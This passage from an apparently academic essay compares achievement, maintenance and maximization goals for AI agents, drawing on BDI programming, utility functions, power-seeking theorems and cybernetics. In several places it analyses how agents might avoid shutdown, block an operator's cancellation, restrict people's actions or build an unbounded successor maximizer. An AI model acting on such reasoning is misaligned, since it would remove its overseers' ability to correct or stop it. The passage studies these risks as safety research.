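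Thangarajah and colleagues require *R* and *P* to be achievement goals, so each round of work has its own end point even though the upkeep doesn't. Regev and Wegmann similarly describe a norm maintained through a series of corrective actions. A failed repair doesn't end the maintenance goal, which lasts until *S* or *F* becomes true. If the programmer chooses conditions that never come true, the goal lasts as long as the agent does.

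Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, reported that almost all BDI platforms supported only reactive maintenance, which they saw as a compromise between what programmers can express and what computers can handle. A reactive agent needs only the current reading, while a proactive one needs a model of what will happen next.

Agent programs often don't contain a maintenance goal. Bordini and colleagues describe a robot with a rule that sends it to its charger when the battery is low. The designer wrote the rule to keep the charge above some level, but that goal isn't in the program, so the robot can't take it into account when it chooses between other goals.

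### How upkeep can veto a task

A purely reactive maintenance goal doesn't affect anything else while its condition is true, so the agent could start forty data transfers at once, overheat the hall and only then respond. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out that preventing a violation may require an agent to refrain from some actions, and that their simple activation rules don't easily capture this.

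An agent with lookahead checks how its plans would affect the maintained condition before it carries them out. Suppose the hall is at 24 °C and each concurrent batch of transfers adds 1 °C. Three batches would warm the air to 27 °C and four to 28 °C, so the agent runs three and holds back the fourth. Harland and colleagues argue that if an agent knows that pursuing an achievement goal will break a maintenance goal, it should suspend or abort the achievement goal. The agent may also be able to find a subset of its achievement goals that it can pursue together without breaking a maintenance goal.

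Late in its search, the robot Alpha has 30 minutes of battery left and predicts that it will take at least 15 minutes to reach the area it still has to cover. Since it would also need to get back, it recharges first.

Sometimes every plan for the achievement goal would break the maintenance goal. If even one batch of transfers would overheat the hall, the agent has to wait for cooler weather, ask for a different task or give up the migration. An operator who would accept 27.5 °C for ten minutes to get the migration done has to write that exception into the condition, because a yes-or-no condition treats half a degree over the limit the same as ten degrees over.

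### Owing upkeep to someone else

So far the goals have belonged to the agent alone, but delegation adds a second party, who has a claim on the work and may be the only one entitled to cancel it. *Maintenance commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2023) gives a formal account of this relationship for upkeep. Telang and colleagues argue that real agreements allow for repair, whereas earlier researchers had treated a promise of upkeep as a promise that a condition would always hold, which a single lapse breaks for good. A gardener who has promised a green lawn can treat it when it turns brown, and a homeowner who misses a mortgage payment can make it up later, with a penalty.

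They write a maintenance commitment as S(*x*, *y*, *l*, *m*, *d*, *f*). The debtor *x* commits to the creditor *y* that once *l* is true, *x* will maintain *m* until *d* is true, and *f* is the condition that counts as failure. In the server hall, a cooling agent might commit to the operator that once the contract is signed, it will keep the air in range until the contract expires, with heat damage to the servers as the failure condition. The parties' positions then change as follows:

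| What happens | Where it leaves the parties |
|---|---|
| The contract isn't signed yet | The cooling agent owes nothing and can withdraw freely |
| The operator signs | The cooling agent owes air within the range |
| The air leaves the range | The cooling agent owes a repair but hasn't violated the commitment |
| The air returns to the range | The commitment continues as before |
| Heat damages the servers while the air is out of range | The cooling agent has violated the commitment |
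| The cooling agent cancels after the signing | The cooling agent has violated the commitment |
| The operator releases the cooling agent | The commitment ends without a violation |
| The contract expires | The cooling agent has satisfied the commitment |

In this model an agent may terminate its own goals at any time. But it violates a commitment if it cancels after the signing, though the operator can release it from the commitment at any time. That is close to what a person who delegates upkeep would want, because the agent has to keep going through setbacks but the person can still end the work. Telang and colleagues also suggest that an agent that cancels a commitment may reasonably cancel the goals it adopted to serve that commitment, unless those goals also serve something else. The same reasoning would apply after a release.

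The model leaves some terms to the contract. Like the temporal-logic formula for reactive maintenance, it sets no time limit on repairs, but the operator could add one by counting an hour outside the range as failure. It also sets no penalty for a lapse, though it allows a second commitment, such as to pay compensation, that depends on the state of the first. Finally, it assumes that both parties have accurate sensors and agree on whether the condition holds, but a customer and a contractor are likely to argue about this.

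### Where the stop comes from

Drexler and Yudkowsky recommend tasks that end. BDI agents can finish such a task and leave it alone because they have a rule for when to drop the goal. The condition "every customer is on a new machine" could appear in any of these designs. If it is met on Thursday, an agent that has to achieve it drops the goal then, while one that has to maintain it keeps monitoring it indefinitely. If a fire makes the condition impossible to meet, a blindly committed agent keeps trying, while a single-minded one gives up.

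The rule works because these programs treat belief as a matter of yes or no. In the model of Telang and colleagues, a function returns true if the agent believes a statement and false otherwise. Once it returns true for "every customer has moved", another check can't make the agent more certain. A BDI version of the enchanted broomstick would have stopped pouring as soon as it believed the cauldron was full. (An agent that works with probabilities may never reach a point where another check adds nothing.) The drawback is that a mistaken belief also ends the work. If a faulty report lists customer 12 as moved, the agent stops even though that customer hasn't moved.

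The kind of goal still matters, because a stopping rule of this sort needs a success condition. "Cut the energy cost as far as possible" has none, and nothing like it appears among the goal types that van Riemsdijk and colleagues set out (perform, query, achieve and maintain). A goal that can end makes a stopping rule possible, but someone still has to write the rule.

The stopping rule only partly explains the modest behaviour of BDI agents. Much of it probably comes from the plan library, since an agent with no plan for buying a second data centre won't buy one, whatever its goal is. Some BDI agents can also work out new plans from first principles, and a very capable agent of this type would keep its stopping rule but lose the protection of a limited plan library. The rule applies only when the agent comes to believe that the job is done, impossible or no longer wanted, so it doesn't forbid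 a plan that keeps the operator from cancelling the job.

### Goals written as text

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. It typically receives its goal as text, such as "move every customer to a new machine", and that text remains in the model's input after the last customer has moved. A basic agent has no separate record of whether the goal is active, suspended or dropped, and no rule that compares a success condition with stored beliefs before each step. The run ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another action, or when the surrounding program cuts it off. Whether the model stops at the right moment therefore depends on its behaviour, since the design doesn't guarantee it.

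A record is necessary because whether a job is finished depends partly on what has already happened. If customer 12 is back on an old machine, an agent that is still migrating should move it, while an agent that has closed the job should leave it alone, even though the hall is in the same state in both cases. Yadav and Sardina ran into this problem when designing a method for checking BDI programs automatically. For achievement goals, the method has to track which goals each agent has already met, and the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of goals. For reactive maintenance goals, it needs only the current state, because the agent takes up a goal again whenever its condition is false. The time then grows only polynomially.

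The questions that BDI programmers had to answer also apply to language-model agents. Someone who delegates the migration can specify what counts as success, when to give up, who may cancel and whether to repair a later lapse. If these answers appear only in the instruction, the model has to keep track of them and apply them itself. A developer can instead build them into the program that runs the model. After each step, that program would test whether any customer is still on an old machine, and end the run when none is. This restores an enforced stop, at least where a program can test the condition. A program can easily test where a customer's data is, but it is much harder to test whether a report is good enough. Ending the run also doesn't stop processes the agent has started elsewhere, such as a scheduled job that copies data every night.

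## Writing the three kinds of goal as utility functions

Unlike a BDI agent, an expected utility maximizer has no rule for when to drop a goal. It stops only when stopping has at least as much expected utility as carrying on, so its behaviour depends heavily on the utility function used to represent its goal.

### The formulas

The goal's period has *T* steps, such as the hours of a year. At step *t*, let φₜ be 1 if the goal's condition is true and 0 otherwise. Let *x*ₜ be a measured value, such as the air temperature, and let *x*\* be its best value. Let *q*ₜ be the amount of some quantity the agent should increase. Each formula below gives the utility of one complete history.

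| Goal | Utility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | $\max_t \varphi_t$ | 1 if the condition is true at some step, otherwise 0 |
| Maintenance, every step | $\min_t \varphi_t$ | 1 if the condition is true at every step, otherwise 0 |
| Maintenance, share of steps | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \varphi_t$ | the fraction of steps at which the condition is true |
| Maintenance, penalty | $-\sum_t (x_t - x^*)^2$ | 0 at best, and lower for every deviation |
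| Maximization, final | $q_T$ | the amount at the last step |
| Maximization, summed | $\sum_t q_t$ | the total over all steps |

The achievement formula gives a migration that finishes on Tuesday the same score as one that finishes an hour before Friday's deadline. If the agent realizes on Thursday that it can't finish in time, moving the remaining customers adds nothing to its score, though the operator would probably still want them moved.

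For a maximization goal, the choice between the final and the summed version can change what the agent does. A sales agent scored on the number of subscribers on 31 December could raise its score by giving away subscriptions at Christmas. If its score is the number of subscribers added up over every day of the year, the giveaway adds very little. The summed version suits minimizing energy cost, with *q*ₜ as the negative of the cost in hour *t*.

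The operator's most sensible instruction, to use the least energy that keeps the air in range, needs a combined formula. One option is to charge the agent a price λ for every hour outside the range:

$$U = -\text{energy cost} - \lambda \times \text{hours out of range}$$

With this penalty, the agent will break the limit whenever keeping to it costs more than λ. If λ is €50 and cooling costs €80 an hour on a hot afternoon, the agent saves €30 an hour by letting the hall overheat. A λ of €1 million would prevent that, but the agent would then spend up to €1,000 an hour to remove a 0.1 percent risk of leaving the range.

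### Three scores for the same year

Suppose the air has a 0.1 percent chance of being out of range in any given hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it stays in range for all 8,760 hours of a year is 0.999^8760, or about 0.016 percent, which is the expected score on the every-step version of the goal. The expected score on the share version is 99.9 percent.

If better equipment cuts the hourly risk to one in a million, the every-step score rises to 99.1 percent, while the share score rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An agent with the every-step formula should therefore give up almost anything else it values to get the equipment, and an agent with the share formula has hardly any reason to get it, even though the operator might have described both goals as "keep the air in range".

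The every-step version also gives the agent no reason to repair the cooling after a failure, because once the air has been out of range for a single hour, the score is 0 whatever happens next. With the ordinary equipment, the chance of having avoided such a failure drops below one half after 29 days. Most agreements about upkeep are closer to the maintenance commitments of Telang and colleagues, which remain in force after a lapse as long as somebody repairs it.

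These figures assume that bad hours are independent. In a real hall they would come in runs, because a broken fan stays broken until somebody fixes it. If each breakdown lasts ten hours on average, the same 0.1 percent of bad hours amounts to fewer than one breakdown a year. The chance of a year without any is then about 42 percent, while the share score is unchanged.

The share version doesn't measure how far out of range the air is, so an hour at 28 °C counts the same as an hour at 60 °C. The penalty version accounts for severity, but it can rank years in the wrong order. With a best value of 22 °C, a year at a steady 24 °C scores −4 × 8,760, or −35,040. A year at 22 °C except for eight hours at 60 °C scores better, at −1,444 × 8, or −11,552, even though the heat might well have ruined the servers. Setting the penalty to zero inside the range fixes this case, because the steady year then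 scores 0.

Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) write in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* that goals with a best value have had little attention in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They built eight test environments around homeostasis, bounded objectives, diminishing returns and related themes.

### Why a finite goal can take unlimited effort

The achievement formula has a highest possible score of 1, but an expected utility maximizer might not stop once it has reached it. Arbital uses the enchanted broomstick to explain why. The broomstick has to fill a cauldron by 1 pm, and its utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron, has a deadline, and seems to need only a few buckets of water.

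However, the broomstick chooses between plans by expected utility. When the only possible utilities are 0 and 1, expected utility is simply the probability of success:

$$E[U \mid \text{plan}] = P(\text{cauldron full} \mid \text{plan})$$

This probability never quite reaches 1, because however full the cauldron looks, the broomstick's cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupted. Arbital cites Cromwell's rule, which advises against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that evidence could bear on. Each extra bucket therefore raises the probability slightly, and nothing else affects the score. There is always a plan with more effort and slightly higher expected utility, so the broomstick works as hard as it can until the workshop floods.

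The weakest step is the claim that another bucket always helps, because at some point the extra water might be more likely to crack the cauldron than to fill it. But the argument holds as long as some action, such as installing another camera or guarding the cauldron, still reduces the doubt a little.

The every-step version of maintenance has the same problem, because the probability that the air stays in range for every hour of the year can't reach 1 either. An expected utility maximizer with either goal is in effect maximizing a probability. The remaining difference from a true maximization goal is how much more utility the agent can gain. Once the broomstick is 99 percent sure that it has filled the cauldron, all further effort can raise its expected utility by at most 0.01. That is enough to make it flood the workshop if nothing else counts toward its utility, but may not be if something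 else does.

### Putting a price on effort

Suppose the agent has finished the migration and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that at least one customer wasn't moved. It can run checks, each of which halves that chance and subtracts 0.001 from its utility.

| Check | Doubt afterwards | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.00125 | 0.001 |
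| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.000625 | 0.001 |

A fourth check would lower expected utility, so the agent stops after three. It is still an expected utility maximizer, and it still has some doubt.

The result isn't very sensitive to the size of the penalty, because each check gains half as much as the one before. If the penalty per check is a thousand times smaller, at 0.000001, the agent stops after 13 checks. The result would be more sensitive for an agent whose later efforts were nearly as useful as its earlier ones. A designer could set the penalty from the value of the job. If the completed migration is worth €1 million to the operator, a penalty of 0.001 corresponds to €1,000 per check.

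The same penalty per check leads to different choices under the two versions of the maintenance goal. The better cooling equipment raises the share score by 0.000999, slightly less than the penalty for one check, so an agent with the share formula wouldn't accept a penalty that large to get the equipment. The equipment raises the every-step score by about 0.991, so an agent with the every-step formula would accept the penalty for 990 checks to get it.

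An effort penalty restrains the agent only as far as it covers the effects people care about. If it covers the agent's own computing time but not other people's machines, running the checks on a customer's server adds no penalty. As in the example of the 100 paperclips, a copy of the agent without the penalty could keep working forever while adding little to the original's penalty. A designer can penalize those effects too, but only the ones they anticipate.

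### Accepting what is good enough

If Arbital's broomstick is a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 on expected utility, it looks for a plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron, carries it out and does no more. A plan with a 99 percent chance is no better by this rule, so the broomstick has no reason to keep looking for improvements.

The threshold must apply to expected utility rather than to utility itself. The cauldron goal already counted 90 percent full as good enough, and this didn't stop the flood. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) draws the same distinction with paperclips. An agent that is content with a certain level of utility is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and it may keep recounting its paperclips to be more certain that it has enough. An agent that aims for an expected utility of nine is content once it is 90 percent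 sure that it has made ten.

However, a plan can meet a threshold on an average even if it will almost certainly produce nothing. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of nine million paperclips also has an expected value of nine. This can't happen with the cauldron, because its utility is never more than 1.

The satisficer has no reason to flood the workshop, but nothing forbids it from doing so, since a flood also fills the cauldron. Arbital acknowledges this and adds that the broomstick could even destroy the world after 1 pm. The threshold would have to be combined with limits on effort and side effects.

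Armstrong objects that satisficers may become maximizers. A satisficer can pass its threshold by building a maximizer with the same goal, or by turning into one, because a maximizer would reach almost any reachable threshold. This plan might also be easy to find, since the satisficer doesn't need to work out how to fill the cauldron if it can make something that will.

The objection shows that such a plan is acceptable to a satisficer, but "want" in Armstrong's title overstates this. Carrying a few buckets is equally acceptable under the satisficer's rule. Which plan it adopts depends on its search order and on how high the threshold is. If the job is easy and the threshold is 95 percent, many ordinary plans should pass. If the threshold is 99.9999 percent, very few may pass, and those that do probably resemble a maximizer's plans. A satisficer therefore offers the least protection on difficult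 jobs with strict standards.

### Aiming for a value instead of a maximum

Aspiration-based agents have an upper limit as well as a lower one. They aim for the expected total of some quantity to equal a given value, called the aspiration, or to fall within a given interval. A satisficer is the special case in which the upper end of the interval is the highest total the agent could reach.

Suppose the agent can move either three or six customers tonight, and the operator wants five on average. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach, here three and six. Since five lies between them, it chooses at random between an action that falls short and one that overshoots, moving six customers with probability two thirds and three with probability one third. When a job takes several steps, the agent repeats this at each step, adjusting the aspiration to its new situation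 to keep the overall average on target. One such algorithm provably meets the aspiration exactly if the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly and the aspiration was attainable at the start.

The guarantee covers only the average outcome. An agent that should get one apple in two days, and can buy at most one a day, might toss a coin each morning to decide whether to buy one. It would average one apple, but it would end up with none a quarter of the time and two another quarter of the time.

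The main attraction of this approach is that, while usually only one or a few plans maximize a quantity, many meet an aspiration, and a designer can use other criteria to choose a safe one among them. Without such criteria, the agent can meet a moderate average by extreme means. For example, an agent asked to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

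Simple rules against extreme actions don't necessarily work. In the designers' example, an agent had to collect 14 apples in a week and could take at most six a day. Under one rule, it took six on each of the first two days. Under another, it did nothing for four days and then had to take six on each of the last two. The designers blamed the failures on rules that accounted for only one step ahead, and turned to measures that take later actions into account.

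An upper limit does not fully answer Armstrong's objection. It rules out simply building a maximizer that is 99.99 percent certain to fill the cauldron, because that overshoots an aspiration of 95 to 97 percent. But the agent could still meet the aspiration by building the maximizer with a probability of 96 percent and otherwise doing nothing. The designers left agents that get others to maximize for later work. A cap on the chance of success is also strange for a migration, since the operator would prefer 99 percent to 96. An upper limit fits quantities such as temperature much better, because too high a temperature is itself a failure.

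### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom argued informally that survival and resources help an agent achieve very different final goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved theorems about a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a finite Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of states. The agent always knows the current state, and the chances of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that yields the highest possible total reward, with later rewards discounted, or the highest long-run average reward.

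"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It measures the power of a state by drawing reward functions from a distribution, calculating how well an optimal agent could do from that state under each one, leaving out the reward for the state itself, and averaging the results. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random draws is higher on average than a single draw.

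The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, where "most" is judged by comparing the different ways to shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a copy of the futures open after another, then, under some further conditions, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more futures as favour the other. For agents that maximize long-run average reward, Turner and colleagues also prove that most shuffles make it optimal to avoid ending up in any one particular resting state, such as shutdown. An agent can pass through most resting states on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave shutdown, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter it.

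*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, so a maximizer survives in the other four.

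They assume that the satisficer picks at random among all outcomes that meet the threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are both acceptable. In the two of six cases where death is worth 0, the satisficer certainly survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are acceptable, so its chance of dying is one half. Two assignments therefore make survival more likely than death, and none makes death more likely. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if the larger set of outcomes contains *n* copies of the smaller one, at least *n* times as many shuffles favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

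In this example, the maximizer is certain to avoid death in four of the six assignments, and the satisficer in only two. Averaged over all six, both die a third of the time, but this doesn't show that they pursue survival equally hard, because a player that ignored utilities and picked an outcome at random would die just as often. Turner and Tadepalli's results also cover random choice and agents that minimize utility. The theorem depends on there being more ways to survive than to die.

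Shuffling the rewards also hides differences between the three kinds of goal, because it replaces their formulas with others that no operator would choose. The migration formula gives a score of 1 to every history in which the migration finishes by Friday, including those in which the operator then switches the agent off. Unless some doubt remains about whether the job is done, the agent loses nothing by being off on Saturday. With a ten-year maintenance or maximization goal, shutdown lowers the score unless something else takes over the work.

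Turner and colleagues state that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They note that agents in the real world often can't observe the whole situation and rarely learn optimal policies. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, although they suggest that it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

The later paper's results apply only to decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing parameters such as the utilities can redirect the agent from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. An agent that always makes the same choice isn't retargetable, and neither is one too incompetent to reach the other outcomes. DQN, an early deep-learning program for playing Atari games, never got out of the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so none of the rewards considered in the paper could have sent it elsewhere.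 Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents.

### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

The formulas at the start of this section score whole histories, but reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a reward at each step. The share, penalty and summed formulas convert easily because they are already sums over steps, but the achievement formula does not. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for every hour in which the migration is complete, the designer has turned the achievement goal into a maintenance goal. If it gets 1 each time a customer arrives on a new machine, it can collect more reward by moving the same customer back and forth. The reward must depend on a record of what has already happened, such as a flag showing whether the agent has been rewarded for that customer.

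*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks can't be expressed without such a record. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and possibly the next state. The paper considered three ways to describe a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. For each, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures. In a grid world where the state is just the agent's position, one such task is "always move in the same direction", with any of the four directions allowed.

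Another of their examples works for the server hall. Suppose there are two cooling units, A and B, and the operator wants one to run by day and the other by night, so that neither wears out. It doesn't matter which runs when, so A then B and B then A are both acceptable schedules. The state is day or night, and the action is the choice of unit. A designer would need rewards that make both schedules better than running A all the time or B all the time.

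No such rewards exist. The two acceptable schedules together earn each of the four possible rewards once: A by day, B by night, B by day and A by night. The two unacceptable schedules together also earn each of the four once. The two pairs therefore have the same total, and both schedules in one pair can't beat both schedules in the other. (Discounting the night's reward doesn't help, because it affects both pairs equally.)

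The designer can solve this by recording in the state which unit ran during the day, so that the reward can depend on it. The task is then easy to express, but the designer has to notice what the agent needs to remember. Abel and colleagues consider only rewards that don't depend on history, because these are standard in reinforcement learning and because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them may be impractical.

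They also give efficient algorithms for finite environments that either find a reward function for a given task or report that none exists. They applied one of these algorithms to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the expressible fraction fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Even when a task is expressible in each of several environments, no single reward function may work in all of them.

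*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express three kinds of task: multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal. An operator could easily give instructions of each kind. "Cut costs, but never at the expense of uptime" has more than one objective. "Avoid a terrible year, even if the average bill is a little higher" is sensitive to risk. "Migrate the customers in a way that keeps it possible to move them all back" is modal, because it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does.

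## What it takes to hold a variable steady

A utility function for upkeep scores how well an agent kept the hall in range, but it doesn't show how much the agent must know and be able to do to score well. Supporters of homeostatic objectives hope for an agent that mostly waits and occasionally corrects something. Cybernetics offers some theory about when that hope is realistic.

### Correcting errors and anticipating them

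In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that purposeful behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which a system compares its state with its goal and acts to reduce the difference. A few years later W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine with four connected electrical units. If one unit strayed too far from its resting position, it kept changing its own settings at random until the whole machine settled. Ashby called a system that can reorganize itself this way ultrastable.

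The simplest feedback rule makes the correction proportional to the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write it as

$$u = K(r - y)$$

where *r* is the target, *y* the reading, *u* the correction and *K* the strength of the response. Suppose the target is 22 °C and the cooling removes 10 kW of heat for every degree above it. If the servers give off 30 kW, the air settles at 25 °C, because only there does the cooling remove as much heat as the servers produce. At 60 kW it settles at 28 °C, outside the range. Under this rule the cooling does nothing unless there is an error. A larger *K* narrows the gap, but with a slow sensor the cooling will then overshoot and the temperature will swing up and down.

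Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call this error-controlled regulation and consider it primitive, since some variation always remains. They contrast it with regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance. A cow's brain, for example, has a centre that generates more heat when the blood cools. But if icy air blows past the cow, the blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold.

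An agent in the server hall could do the same by reading the customers' schedules and cooling the air before a large computation starts. BDI researchers describe this as proactive maintenance. It works better than waiting for the temperature to rise, but the agent needs access to the customers' schedules as well as a temperature reading.

### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby's law of requisite variety (*An Introduction to Cybernetics*, 1956) limits what any regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or responses, often measured in bits. The law applies only when, for any fixed response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, a condition that later writers sometimes leave out.

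Suppose the hall has eight possible heat loads. With a spare cooling unit off, these loads bring the air to 22, 23 and so on up to 29 °C. With the unit on, each temperature is 4 °C lower. The agent has two responses, on and off, and the condition holds because under either response the eight loads give eight different temperatures.

The agent has only two responses for eight loads, so at least one response has to deal with four or more loads, and those loads lead to at least four different temperatures. The agent can reach this minimum by leaving the unit off for the four lighter loads and switching it on for the four heavier ones, which keeps the air at 22, 23, 24 or 25 °C. *Ashby Ch 11*, a set of notes on Ashby's book, gives the general rule that *r* disturbances and *c* responses lead to at least *r*/*c* outcomes. In bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances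 minus that of the responses, which here is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

Keeping the hall between 18 and 27 °C, as instructed, is much easier than holding it at exactly 22 °C, which would require an agent with at least eight responses. Running the spare unit all the time would keep the hall between 18 and 25 °C with no decisions and no thermometer. The agent has to make choices only because the operator also wants to save energy, or because other loads are possible.

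An agent needs enough responses to control a variable, but having enough doesn't guarantee control. If all eight of its responses heat the hall, it can't cool the hall when it gets too hot. The agent also has to tell the disturbances apart. If its only sensor distinguishes "light load" from "heavy load", it can't choose a different response for each of eight loads, and at least four different outcomes will remain.

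Passive protection reduces the number of responses an agent needs. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference page, includes it as a separate term, *K* (unrelated to the *K* in the feedback rule):

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here *V*(*E*) is the variety of the variable to be kept steady, *V*(*D*) that of the disturbances and *V*(*R*) that of the regulator. If a large tank of chilled water evens out the differences between neighbouring loads, so that eight loads have the effect of four, *K* is 1 bit. The agent could then reduce the outcomes to two without adding any new responses.

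### More responses or fewer disturbances

If too much variation remains, the agent can acquire more responses or reduce the disturbances it faces. In the hall, new responses might include another cooling unit, permission to move computations between machines, or a budget for repairs. To reduce disturbances, the agent might add a chilled-water tank or set rules for the people who use the hall.

Suppose the four heavier loads occur only when customers start large computations. If the agent refuses to run these, the spare unit stays off and the air stays at the same four temperatures as before, 22 to 25 °C. The two solutions are equally good by Ashby's count, but refusing stops customers from running the computations they rented the servers for.

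The operator can rule out that restriction by requiring the agent to keep the service running. It is harder to anticipate everyone else who might affect the air temperature. A technician may leave a door open, and the operator may want to lower the power limit, change the range or switch the agent off. An agent whose only goal is to maintain the temperature could have reason to restrict all of these actions.

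Some theorists have applied Ashby's law to companies and even whole nations. In *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, Berrisford (2019) considers this "more art than science". The same reservation applies here, because one can list eight heat loads but not everything people might do to a building over ten years. The law explains why an agent might want wider powers but gives no way to calculate how much power it needs.

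One response can sometimes handle many kinds of disturbance. Hot weather, a new customer and a badly written program all warm the air in a server room, and one adjustable cooling unit can deal with all three. The agent has to match the cooling to the heat, but it often doesn't need to know the heat's source. Power cuts, broken parts and shutdown orders, however, disable the cooling itself. To guard against them, the agent needs generators, suppliers or some influence over people. I expect an agent with a maintenance goal to expand its activities mainly through such efforts to protect its means of control.

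How far an agent expands also depends on how the operator scores the goal. An agent that must keep the variable in range at every step for ten years has a strong reason to build a private fuel depot in case of a rare regional power failure, while one scored on the share of hours in range has hardly any. The operator can also specify that the goal lapses if such a power failure occurs.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

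More responses help only if the agent picks the right one, which suggests that it must understand what it controls. Conant and Ashby claimed to have proved this. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, their paper has over 1,700 citations, although people debate whether it proves the claim in its title.

In their theorem, the state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. In the hall these would be the heat load, the setting of the cooling and the temperature. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the outcomes:

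$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

It is zero if the outcome is always the same.

The main step of the proof shows that a successful regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose one heat load occurs a fifth of the time, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between a response that gives 22 °C and one that gives 24 °C. Under the other loads, the air is at 22 °C for half of all hours and at 24 °C for three tenths. In total, the air is at 22 °C 60% of the time and at 24 °C 40% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the agent always chose 22 °C for that load, the split would be 70 to 30 and the entropy 0.88 bits, so tossing a coin isn't optimal.

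An optimal regulator can switch between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this achieves nothing. The simplest optimal regulator uses one response for each state of the system, so its response is a function of that state. Conant and Ashby call such a function a model. They acknowledge that other optimal regulators need not be models, but consider those regulators unnecessarily complex.

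A bad outcome can have low entropy. If the agent switches the cooling off permanently and the hall stays at 45 °C, the entropy is zero. Conant and Ashby mention other measures of success, including whether the outcome belongs to a set of good ones. They choose entropy because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, regards the use of entropy as a choice rather than a mistake, and restates the theorem for a regulator that maximizes expected utility.

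He mainly objects to the word "model" and to the assumption that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. A regulator that receives the state as an input can qualify as a model by copying that state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that even a constant function qualifies. A rule that always keeps the spare unit on would therefore be a model of the hall. According to *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, the main theorem is correct but trivial.

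Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, at least among deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some set of starting conditions, the agent and its environment stay within the acceptable states forever. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about the environment, and these beliefs change consistently as readings come in. For example, if a thermostat switches the cooling on at 25 °C and off at 21 °C, an observer could interpret "on" as the belief that the air is between 21 and 26 °C.

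But the model may be trivial. A doorstop has one state and no sensors, yet under the theorem an observer can interpret it as always believing that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

The internal model principle (Francis and Wonham, 1976) is a more demanding result from control engineering. In its textbook form, it requires a controller to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance if the controller is to eliminate the error completely and continue to do so when the equipment's properties change slightly.

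The proportional rule left the hall 3 °C too warm. A controller can close this gap by also keeping a running total of past errors and increasing the cooling as the total grows. The total stops changing only when the air is at 22 °C, and by then the cooling matches the heat load. The running total acts as a model of a constant load, because it stays the same until a new error changes it. If the load rose and fell in a regular daily wave, the controller would need an internal daily rhythm to cancel it. That rhythm would also be a model of the load, but a very small one that includes nothing about customers or power companies.

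### Broad knowledge comes from broad tasks

Wentworth identifies four conditions that together require a regulator to carry a fuller model, equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's possible states. The regulator must make optimal decisions, keep information from an earlier moment for use at a later one, and store as little as possible. The information it receives later must also be able to give it enough different problems that any difference in its beliefs about the system would matter for at least one of them.

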